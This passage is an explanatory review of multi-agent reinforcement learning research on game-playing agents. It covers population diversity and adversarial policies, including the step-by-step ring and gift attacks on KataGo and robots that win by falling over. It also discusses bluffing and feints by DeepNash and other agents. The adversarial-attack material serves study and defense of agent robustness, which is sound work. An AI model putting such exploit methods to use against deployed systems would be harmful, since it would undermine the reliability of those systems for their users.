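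"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in cycles. The proof uses strategies that recognize their opponents. Each strategy encodes an identity number in its opening moves, reads its opponent's number the same way, and then looks up in a table whether to win or lose. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible as long as the players can exchange numbers before either result becomes impossible. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has room for a cycle of at least 2^1000. The proof shows that these strategies are possible, but no sensible player would use them, so it doesn't show that training will find them.

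Czarnecki and colleagues studied more ordinary play using about 1,000 agents per game, generated mostly by running search programs at different strengths. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. In the real games they tested, the middle layers were the widest. Human games have a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycles among players rated roughly 1300 to 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports the spinning-top shape in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

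A training population has to be large enough to cover the styles of play at its own skill level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in simulation by starting with a few of the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled without making progress. Above a critical size, which differed between games, nearly all runs reached the strongest agents. On this account, a learner that starts from human games, as AlphaStar did, needs less variety because it begins at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover. However, the simulated learner only picked from existing agents, while a real one has to discover each new policy.

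Games built around unpredictability may not narrow at the top. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and good players have to mix many different divisions. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the game's layers kept growing toward the strongest play. Bluffing games also require mixing, so they may need variety at every level, though a single network that randomizes its play can provide it.

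### Measuring variety

If variety helps, it seems natural to reward agents for being different. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, define two ways to measure the difference. Behavioural diversity compares what policies do:

behavioural diversity = D(ρ_new ‖ ρ_old).

Here ρ(s, a) is how often play reaches situation s and continues with action a, and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. The old distribution comes from the current equilibrium mixture of policies.

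Payoff diversity, which they call response diversity, compares results. Write m for the list of a policy's payoffs against each known opponent. Then

payoff diversity = min over β of ‖Σ β_j m_j − m_new‖²,

where the weights β describe a mixture of the existing policies. The measure is zero if some mixture already gets the same results as the new policy, and it grows as the new results move away from anything a mixture can achieve.

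A policy can score well on both measures and still be useless. An example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, resigning, which loses to every other move. Suppose a population has one policy that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. Its safest mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, and loses 1/3 per game on average to the opponent that does best against it. We can now add a third policy.

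| New policy | Payoffs against rock, paper and scissors | Payoff diversity | Worst-case loss of the safest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resign | −1, −1, −1 | 3.5 | 1/3 |
| Always play scissors | −1, 1, 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Scissors completes the equilibrium. Resigning gets more than three quarters of the diversity score even though it adds nothing. The two moves are equally new by the behavioural measure because the existing policies never make either one.

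Balduzzi and colleagues had tried to exclude agents that merely "lose in new and surprising ways." Their measure, effective diversity, counts only agents that the population's equilibrium mixture uses, and adds up how strongly these agents beat each other. In the training method they derived from it, each of these agents practises only against those it already beats or ties with, the opposite of PFSP. They chose this because rock becomes more like scissors if it trains against paper, and the population loses variety. In Colonel Blotto and a continuous version of it, the resulting populations beat those from self-play, fictitious play and double oracle on the same training budget. But they warn that if every agent has its own peculiar weakness, the method will fill the population with narrow tricks.

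Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove a more general limit in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. They judge a population by the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture, as in the last column of the table, and show that widening the range of payoffs the population can achieve is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering that exploitability. A population with a wider range can even be more exploitable, because the payoffs come only from opponents the population has already met, while exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent.

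Their alternative rewards a new policy for its distance from every mixture of the existing policies, measured by what the policies do. Expanding the set of available mixtures in this way can never make the population more exploitable, but it doesn't always make it less exploitable. For example, adding resignation to a population of rock and paper expands the set but leaves exploitability unchanged. In practice, the method also rewards winning, which discourages resigning. Yao and colleagues report significantly less exploitable policies than earlier versions of PSRO produced. Payoff-based measures can also work without a guarantee. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) used one and reports lower exploitability than other PSRO methods across tens of games.

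### New attackers against population-trained agents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, varied the number of training opponents and then attacked the resulting agents. Despite the title, the procedure they describe has no copying or mutation, so it comes closer than Capture the Flag to isolating the effect of varied opponents.

1. They froze the agent they wanted to make robust and trained n opponents against it. The opponents differed only in the random seed that set their starting networks.
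2. They froze the opponents and trained the main agent against all of them.
3. They alternated these steps until every agent had trained for 25 million steps.
4. They froze the main agent and trained a new adversary against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as many as the victim had.

Each setting had five victims and three adversaries per victim, and all agents learned with PPO. Using n opponents requires n + 1 times as much total training as self-play, because each opponent trains for as long as the main agent.

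One of the two games was a zero-sum version of laser tag, the grid game in which Lanctot and colleagues had found that agents overfit to their partners. The average adversary was beating victims trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the number used to train the victim. Czempin and Gleave then trained victims against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. The number of steps an adversary needed generally rose with the size of the population and almost doubled with 80 opponents, though the results were very noisy and the gains were smaller at the larger sizes.

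This is a small improvement for the computation required. Training with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps in total, and the attacker still needs fewer than 30 million. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while their average results against the self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against the self-play victims may have been less stable. Those victims also varied a lot, and some were hard to beat even though they had no special defence.

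The other game, Simple Push, has an aggressor, a defender and two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the true target. The aggressor does better the closer it is to the target and the further away the defender is. In the original game, the attack failed against self-play agents in either role. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send one of 50 signals. The signals had no effect on the rewards, so the best policy would ignore them. With the channel, an adversary in the defender's role got almost twice the return of the self-play defender. An adversary in the aggressor's role needed about 20 million steps just to match its self-play counterpart.

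Czempin and Gleave conjecture that the defender has the advantage because it knows the true target. The aggressor must watch the defender to work out where to go, so the defender could move in ways that mislead it. That would be a feint, but they did not test whether the adversaries moved this way. The failed attack on the original game is some evidence that movement is not the whole explanation, since a defender could make misleading movements there too. The signals may explain much of the advantage. Either way, the victims reacted to something a perfect opponent would have discounted, like the players in Crawford's model who believe whatever message they receive.

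Training against a population largely removed this weakness. Victims trained against two opponents did about as well under attack as self-play agents did against their usual partners. Adversaries needed at least as many training steps as the victim to get ahead, and with twice as many their lead was still small. Four, eight or sixteen opponents gave no clear improvement over two. Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, which would explain why two opponents were enough. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number needed depends more on how many such strategies a game has than on how many situations can arise in it. This is consistent with the critical population size in the spinning-top simulations.

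The baseline in both games was ordinary self-play with far less total computation. Czempin and Gleave argue that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged. Regularized self-play with the same total computation would be a stronger comparison, but the experiment doesn't show which method would do better.

### Which tricks a population rewards

A varied population favors tricks that work on many opponents over tricks that work on only one. The earlier feint, which gives up k on each attempt and gains g when it succeeds, is worth learning only if the share of opponents who fall for it is above k/g. If one of 20 equally common opponents falls for it, g has to be more than 20 times k. If 15 of them do, g only has to be more than 4/3 of k.

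Agents that can tell their opponents apart are an exception. An agent that recognizes the one vulnerable partner can feint against that partner alone and benefit whenever g exceeds k, not counting what it loses in finding out whom it faces.

In the bluffing game, a bettor can earn more by recognizing which type of caller it faces. Suppose half of the callers always fold and half always call. A bettor that treats them alike learns to bluff with every weak hand and averages 1/2 per hand, compared with 1/3 for the equilibrium bettor. A bettor that remembers earlier hands learns the caller's type from the response to its first bet. It can then bluff with every weak hand against those that always fold, earning 1 per hand, and never bluff against those that always call, earning 1/2, for an average of 3/4.

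Varied opponents don't by themselves push an agent toward unexploitable play. In this population, both the indiscriminate bluffer and the bettor with a memory earn more than the equilibrium bettor, and both are exploitable. A caller can exploit the bettor with a memory through a more elaborate trick, folding to a few small bets to look like a folder and then calling when the stakes rise. Whether training removes this weakness depends on whether the population contains callers that use this trick.

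### Do different seeds share the same blind spots?

Agents that differ only in their random seed have the same network design, learning algorithm and reward. If these make a certain strategy hard to discover, none of the agents may ever use it, and adding more of them won't help. Suppose each opponent has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one opponent finds it is 64% with 20 opponents and 98% with 80. If they all succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 5% however many opponents there are.

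Different seeds produce some variety, which is why Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag agents did so much worse with partners from other runs. In Czempin and Gleave's version of the game, attacks took more computation as the population grew, which would not happen if every seed led to the same opponent. They also expect a new adversary to resemble one of the training opponents, because it learns in a similar way. Such an attacker would also share the population's blind spots.

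This last reply doesn't cover attackers that learn differently from the agents in the population. The Capture the Flag testers found their winning strategy by drawing maps and talking to each other, which none of those agents could do. The reply also doesn't cover attackers that use search or study the victim's network. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that other attacks might defeat their hardened agents.

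Developers can deliberately create larger differences by giving agents different goals, as Capture the Flag did with evolved rewards, or by adding a diversity term to their training. Czempin and Gleave suggest that fewer opponents might achieve the same robustness if they were trained to be as different as possible. The racing method DiffFP (2025) instead builds variety into a single policy. ROA-Star took its variety from build orders in human games, which can't include strategies that no human has tried.

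## Why blind spots survive training: evidence from Go and simulated robots

Newly trained attackers beat the league-trained agent in Street Fighter and, after enough training steps, the population-trained agents in laser tag. These agents had blind spots, which are situations that a generally strong agent handles badly and an opponent can bring about. There are three competing explanations for why blind spots survive training, and each supports a different training method.

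- The agent's strategy may have gone in circles, so that training stopped at a point that some other strategy beats. The remedy would be a stabilized learning rule or an average over past policies.
- Perhaps no training opponent ever used the winning strategy. Developers should then pay for exploiters or a more varied population.
- The network may generalize badly, so that it copes with the exact situations from training but not with close relatives of them. More opponents would then help only slowly, and developers would need a different network or a way to learn more from each example.

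Most of the evidence comes from adversarial policies. An adversarial policy trains against one frozen victim and may be weak against everyone else.

### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that compete in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs. An earlier team had trained these robots against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. This resembles fictitious play, except that the team released individual trained policies rather than an average of past ones.

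Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO for 20 million steps, or 1.5% to 3% of the victim's training. They rewarded the adversary only for winning. It could play the victim as often as needed, but it had no access to the inside of the victim's network. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An adversarial blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, even though it never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner falls over without any contact.

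To check whether the blocker's pose caused the runner's falls, the researchers hid the blocker by replacing its real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker's position hidden | 78% | about 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. An ideal player never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is useless. The runner could already get past a robot lying on the ground, and it lost because of how its network reacted to seeing that pose.

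In You Shall Not Pass and sumo, an adversary has to find the particular strange behaviour that disrupts the victim's play. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's wins, since robots that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. In the penalty shoot-out, however, the random and motionless robots won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

The attack also had limits. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary has fewer joint positions it can use to influence the victim, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

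The obvious defense is to train the victim against its adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner then played badly against its normal opponent. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The retrained runners no longer collapsed when an adversary took a strange pose, but the new adversaries beat them by lying on the ground where the runners would trip over them.

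### The ring that KataGo misjudges

These robots moved less well than people do, so their blind spots might have reflected a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

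The attack works as follows.

1. The adversary starts as a random network and plays against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It therefore plans against the real victim and not against a copy of itself.
3. It begins against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

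The first adversary trained for only 0.13% as long as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained a new adversary against the patched program, it used a completely different method.

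A group of connected stones in Go stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of these points. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the new adversary uses this rule.

1. The adversary builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring lies between two sets of enemy stones.
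4. The adversary fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Both players can see the whole board in Go, so the attack is an exploitative strategy and not a bluff.

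More search reduced the adversary's win rate but did not stop the attack:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best humans. A move with ten million visits takes over an hour, even on high-end consumer hardware.

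The adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's total and a much larger share than the robots' adversaries needed. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so the researchers had not simply found a more efficient way to train a strong Go program.

This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of games, in which cycles become rare among the strongest players. But Czarnecki and colleagues sampled mostly search programs, so their sample would probably not include a player this bad at Go in general and this good at beating one strong program.

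Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

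For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, used ordinary play to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, in a match where he received two extra stones, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He had studied the program for months, and he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with the same handicap. The two KataGo versions and playing conditions differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but knowing about one blind spot seems to have helped far more than being the best player in the world.

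### Three defenses and the attacks that broke them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

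In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two alternatives. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and that nobody can beat reliably with little compute. They trained new adversaries against each defense, because a defended program's results against an old attack are weak evidence of how it will do against a new one.

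By then, the developers had more than doubled the amount of training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues found that this stopped the original adversary completely, but fine-tuning the adversary raised its win rate back to as much as 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense. They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's groups, which had been effectively dead, then survives. The mistake is odd because the input to KataGo's network includes a list of the moves this rule forbids.

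The second defense alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. With enough search, each new KataGo usually beat all the previous adversaries in more than 95% of games. The ninth adversary still learned to beat the final KataGo, using about a quarter as much training compute.

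Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the final network, without using any of the intermediate versions. It learned another ring attack, which they named after "atari", the Go term for stones the opponent can capture on the next move. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains part of how the attack works. The adversary gets its victim to build "bamboo joints" into the ring. A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones with a gap of two points between them. The shape is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other.

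For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo and the other programs with this weakness used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that the test fails on large groups. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but still misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11×11.

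| Defended program | Original ring adversary wins | New attack | New adversary wins | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 0% | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent at most | Ring, ninth adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent at most | Ring with many stones in atari | 81% | 512 |
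| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did make some attacks harder. The atari adversary won only 4% of games when its victim used 4,096 visits, and the gift attack also became less effective with more search. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. But a defender can't rely on more search to stop every attack, because the ninth adversary and the larger ring still worked at 65,536 visits.

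### What has changed since 2024

A later result is more encouraging about changing the network's architecture. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had trained on the same million human games, so the architecture probably explains the difference. However, the games came from an adversary trained against KataGo. Every defense in the table also looked good against that adversary, and an attacker trained against the mixed network might do much better.

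KataGo has also kept improving. Its website announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the project has released transformer networks too. There seems to be no published attack on any of these networks, so it is unclear whether the ring still works against them. The ratings on KataGo's website don't measure this, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to build a ring.

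### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Cycling is the least supported explanation. Unlike rock-paper-scissors and the bluffing game, Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so at least one optimal policy never randomizes. KataGo could still have cycled among imperfect strategies, but the nine rounds of attack and defense show no sign of this. Later versions of KataGo and of the adversary kept beating each other's earlier versions. The robots had trained against old versions of their opponents, which should also have damped cycles, but the adversaries still beat them.

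One piece of evidence for cycling comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that an adversary that beat the latest KataGo network also beat one from a quarter of the way through training, but not a much earlier one. KataGo may have learned to handle rings and later lost the ability. It seems more likely that the early network played differently and didn't build the ring, since the researchers also found attacks that worked on the early network and failed on later ones.

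The lack of certain opponents in training explains more of the blind spot. Self-play rarely rewards an agent for building a group for the opponent to surround and then surrounding the opponent in turn, because against most players this just loses stones. KataGo's training games would therefore rarely have included a large ring under attack. Starting fewer than one training game in a thousand from such positions was enough to stop the original adversary, as we would expect if the problem was a lack of examples.

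Gleave and colleagues suggest how self-play can keep such opponents out of training. Two agents may settle at a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change to its strategy, although a completely different strategy would win. Ordinary training changes strategies in small steps, so it never reaches the winning one. An adversary that starts from a random network is not near the equilibrium, so it can find that strategy. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, after finding that a transformer made the same mistake as the convolutional networks.

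But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and was also vulnerable to the ring. Self-play against a single partner therefore can't be the whole cause. Strong human players seldom build such rings either, so the vulnerability may arise because these positions are rare in the training games, whether those come from humans or self-play.

I find poor generalization the most convincing explanation for why the defenses failed. After nine rounds, KataGo had trained against nine ring attacks, including the original, and still lost to a ring with a smaller group inside it and to one with more stones in atari. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, and a novice who learns the idea once can defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned a separate answer to each variation it met. The runner in You Shall Not Pass also fits this explanation,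 because it easily beat the adversary once the researchers removed the information that its network handled badly.

Generalization and missing opponents are closely related, though, because the better a network generalizes, the fewer opponents it needs to meet in training. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no training method can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The practical question is how many attacks a network has to meet before it can handle a whole class of them. Nine ring attacks were not enough for KataGo. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit, since each new win already takes the attacker more compute than it did against the undefended networks.

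### Was the repeated training a fair test of leagues?

Nine rounds of attack and defense amount to a small league with one main agent and one exploiter. The result therefore looks like evidence against league training, though supporters could reply that this league left out the features meant to produce variety. AlphaStar reset its exploiters, but Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary starting from the previous one, and all nine adversaries used rings.

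Training an adversary from a different starting point sometimes produces a different attack. The researchers trained both the gift adversary and the atari adversary from the same early version, which had not yet learned the ring. The gift adversary found the gift attack, but the atari adversary rediscovered the ring, even though the network it played against had spent nine rounds learning to defend against it. The atari adversary's success suggests that a lack of variety was not the only problem. A league with more varied exploiters might have found the gift attack and fixed that weakness, but still left KataGo open to the next variation on the ring.

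The experiment also bears on the dispute over why AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on. Tseng and colleagues' fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries also did relatively badly against the networks they had trained to beat. But the ninth adversary beat those networks, even when the networks used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that those networks were no more robust than the final network.

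Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as the defense, or about 95% of the total, compared with three quarters for the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. A league with many different exploiters would need far more compute unless there were a more efficient way to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possibility, MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations that an agent handles badly and does so without training an opponent.

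Tseng and colleagues mention PSRO and DeepNash, the Stratego agent trained by regularized self-play, as methods that might discover ring attacks and train them away, but they did not test either. The closest evidence comes from much smaller games. In laser tag, for example, Czempin and Gleave found that population training made attacks slower but did not stop them.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

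Researchers could train four Go programs with equal compute: one by plain self-play, one by regularized self-play, one in a league with exploiters and one in a varied population. They would then freeze each program, train several new adversaries against it, and measure how much compute an adversary needs before it wins half its games. Some adversaries should start from random networks and others from known attacks, because a single failed attack may only mean that the adversary got stuck. Training every program twice, once with a convolutional network and once with Ju and colleagues' mixed design, would show how much the network design matters.

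| Main cause of blind spots | Program that is hardest to attack | Effect of changing the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Regularized self-play | Small |
| Opponents never met | League or varied population | Small |
| Poor generalization | No clear winner | Large |

If regularized self-play does better than plain self-play, the reason could be that its penalty reduces cycling or that it exposes the program to a wider range of positions during training. If cycling is the cause, some earlier versions of the plain self-play program should beat the adversaries that defeat the final one. If none can, the wider range of positions is the likelier explanation.

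The results might also differ by type of attack. A league could resist unfamiliar tricks, such as the gift attack, and still lose to small variations on tricks it had trained against. That would mean that both missing opponents and poor generalization contribute to blind spots, and developers would need to know which kind of attack was easier to find.

The experiment would take a lot of compute, but not an absurd amount. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program took 563 GPU-days to train, so eight programs of that size would take about 4,500. The atari adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of its games at 256 visits, so three attacks of that length on each program would add 12,000. The total, about 16,500 GPU-days, is roughly what KataGo's training had used when Wang and colleagues first attacked it. Using an 11×11 board could greatly reduce the compute needed, since it has only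 a third as many points as a 19×19 board. It was still large enough for the transformer to misjudge rings.

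## Whether robust training removes bluffs and feints or refines them

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its network misjudges a board that both players can see. Better training could in principle remove that kind of trick completely. Bluffs and feints instead rely on information the opponent doesn't have, and views differ on whether better training removes or refines them.

One view is that deception is a by-product of weak opponents. An agent bluffs because its training partners fold too easily, and it will stop once they improve. Crawford's model of misleading messages fits this view, since the deceiver's gains disappear when sophisticated players become common. The other view is that in games with hidden information, the best policy includes deception at a certain rate, so better training brings an agent to that rate and keeps it there. Perolat and colleagues take this second view.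 They expected DeepNash, their Stratego agent, to bluff occasionally because it was learning an equilibrium.

### A test for deceptive moves

The two views can each be right about different moves. To tell which applies, we can ask whether a deceptive move still pays against a best response. The test has to look at the whole policy, not the single move. Let r be how often a policy uses the deceptive move, and let

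G(r) = min over σ of u(π_r, σ)

be what that policy earns against its best response. If G is highest at r = 0, the move works only on opponents who make mistakes, and robust training should remove it. If G is highest at some positive rate, robust training should move the agent to that rate, even if it has to deceive more often than before. In the bluffing game, G peaks at a bluffing rate of 1/3.

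Feints can fall into either group. Take the earlier feint, with a cost of k = 1 and a gain of g = 4 if the defender moves to meet it. Half the time, though, the attacker has a full army on that flank and not just a token force. A full army always attacks, gaining L if the defender stays put and nothing if the defender responds. The defender sees the movement but not the size of the force. If the attacker feints with a fraction f of its token forces and the defender responds with probability d, the attacker earns on average

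½·L(1 − d) + ½·f(d·g − k).

The terms in d cancel when f = L/g. The table shows what the attacker earns against a defender who plays a best response.

| Share of token forces that feint | Flank worth nothing (L = 0) | Flank worth 2 (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A feint survives robust training only if the same movement could also be a real attack. If the flank is worth nothing, the defender can ignore every movement there, and each feint loses the attacker 1. If a real attack there would hurt, the defender can't ignore the movements, and the attacker does best by feinting half the time. Robust training would then teach an attacker to feint even if it had never done so before.

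Nobody can calculate G for a game as large as Stratego. A developer could approximate the test by freezing an agent, blocking the deceptive move in a copy, and training a new attacker against each, though the comparison would be imperfect because one attacker might learn better than the other. The evidence from large games is less direct. It consists of descriptions of play, along with results against people who had some chance to adapt.

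### Three bluffs by DeepNash

In Stratego, a higher-numbered piece usually captures a lower one, and the strongest piece is the 10. But the Spy, the weakest movable piece, captures the 10 if it attacks first. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are. Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people on the Gravon website.

The first is a positive bluff, in which a player moves a weak piece as if it were strong. DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with an unrevealed piece, as if it were the 10. The opponent led the piece next to its own Spy and attacked with the Spy. The piece was a Scout, which ranks 2 and beats the Spy, so the opponent lost its best means of capturing DeepNash's real 10. DeepNash had risked little, since each player starts with eight Scouts.

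The second is a negative bluff, in which a player makes a strong piece look weak. DeepNash advanced its unrevealed 10. The opponent apparently took this for a positive bluff with a weaker piece, perhaps the Spy approaching the opponent's own 10, and attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

In the third, more complicated bluff, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured the opponent's 5, which Perolat and colleagues credit to the bluff. The capture also protected the bluff, because the 5 could have taken the Scout and revealed that it was not the Spy.

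The positive and negative bluffs support each other in the same way as weak and strong hands in the bluffing game. If only strong pieces chased an 8, the opponent could always retreat, and if only weak pieces did, the opponent could always attack. DeepNash chases with both, so neither response is safe, as we would expect of deception that survives against a best response.

However, these three chosen examples don't show how often DeepNash bluffs or whether it bluffs at the right rate. The claims about what the opponents believed are also the researchers' interpretation. They say they use words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way.

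DeepNash's setups are another example of deception that depends on frequency. It almost always puts its Flag on the back row and often surrounds it with Bombs, which only one kind of piece can defuse, but occasionally it leaves the Flag without Bombs. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, thinks this is right because the unpredictability makes the endgame harder for the opponent. Opponents could find the Flag by looking for Bombs if DeepNash always used them to guard it, but never guarding it would make it too easy to capture.

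DeepNash also learned to value hidden information even when it wasn't bluffing. In one game, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The locations of the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were known, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been revealed. It went on to win. In another game, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but didn't, probably because that would have revealed the 9.

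### What the rules allow and what agents did

Sokota and colleagues say that good play in Barrage Stratego takes more bluffing and sandbagging than the full game does. Sandbagging means acting weaker than one is, like DeepNash's disguised 10. Their claim is about the game, and the evidence that their agent, Ataraxos, bluffs well is indirect. It won all four of its 50-game series against three players who had each won the Barrage world championship twice. If the game requires bluffing, an agent that never bluffed would probably have lost to them. An agent that bluffed far too often should also have had trouble, because an expert could notice this over 50 games and start attacking its unknown pieces. But the results don't show how often Ataraxos bluffed or which of its wins depended on bluffs.

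The evidence for feints in Generals.io is weaker still. Straka and colleagues explain that the rules allow a player to threaten one flank to hide a real attack elsewhere, or to send an army through the fog to strike an undefended base from behind. Their results show that the agent wins, but they don't show that it uses feints to do so.

Generals.io also limits how much a player can hide, because a public scoreboard shows each player's total army and territory. A defender can calculate the largest force that might be out of sight, so a feint can mislead them about where an army is but not about how many troops the attacker has.

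Straka and colleagues come closest to studying deception when they analyze how their agent locates the enemy base. One attention head in the agent's network gives some areas of the map more weight than others. After first contact but before the agent had seen the base, the area with the most weight contained the base on 32% of turns and was within one area of it on 79%, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guessing. This suggests that the agent keeps track of something its opponent is hiding, which would help it see through a feint. The result doesn't show whether the agent itself feints.

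Researchers could answer these questions because the team has released the agent's replays. They could count how often a small force approaches one flank shortly before the main army attacks another. They would also have to check whether the defender moved troops in response, and compare the count with games in which the agent had no second attack under way. Otherwise they might mistake ordinary scouting or an abandoned attack for a feint.

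### Poker and very large bets

The bluffs of Libratus come closer to passing the test. This poker program beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with Noam Brown, who helped develop Libratus. Human players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. An expert with the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to call.

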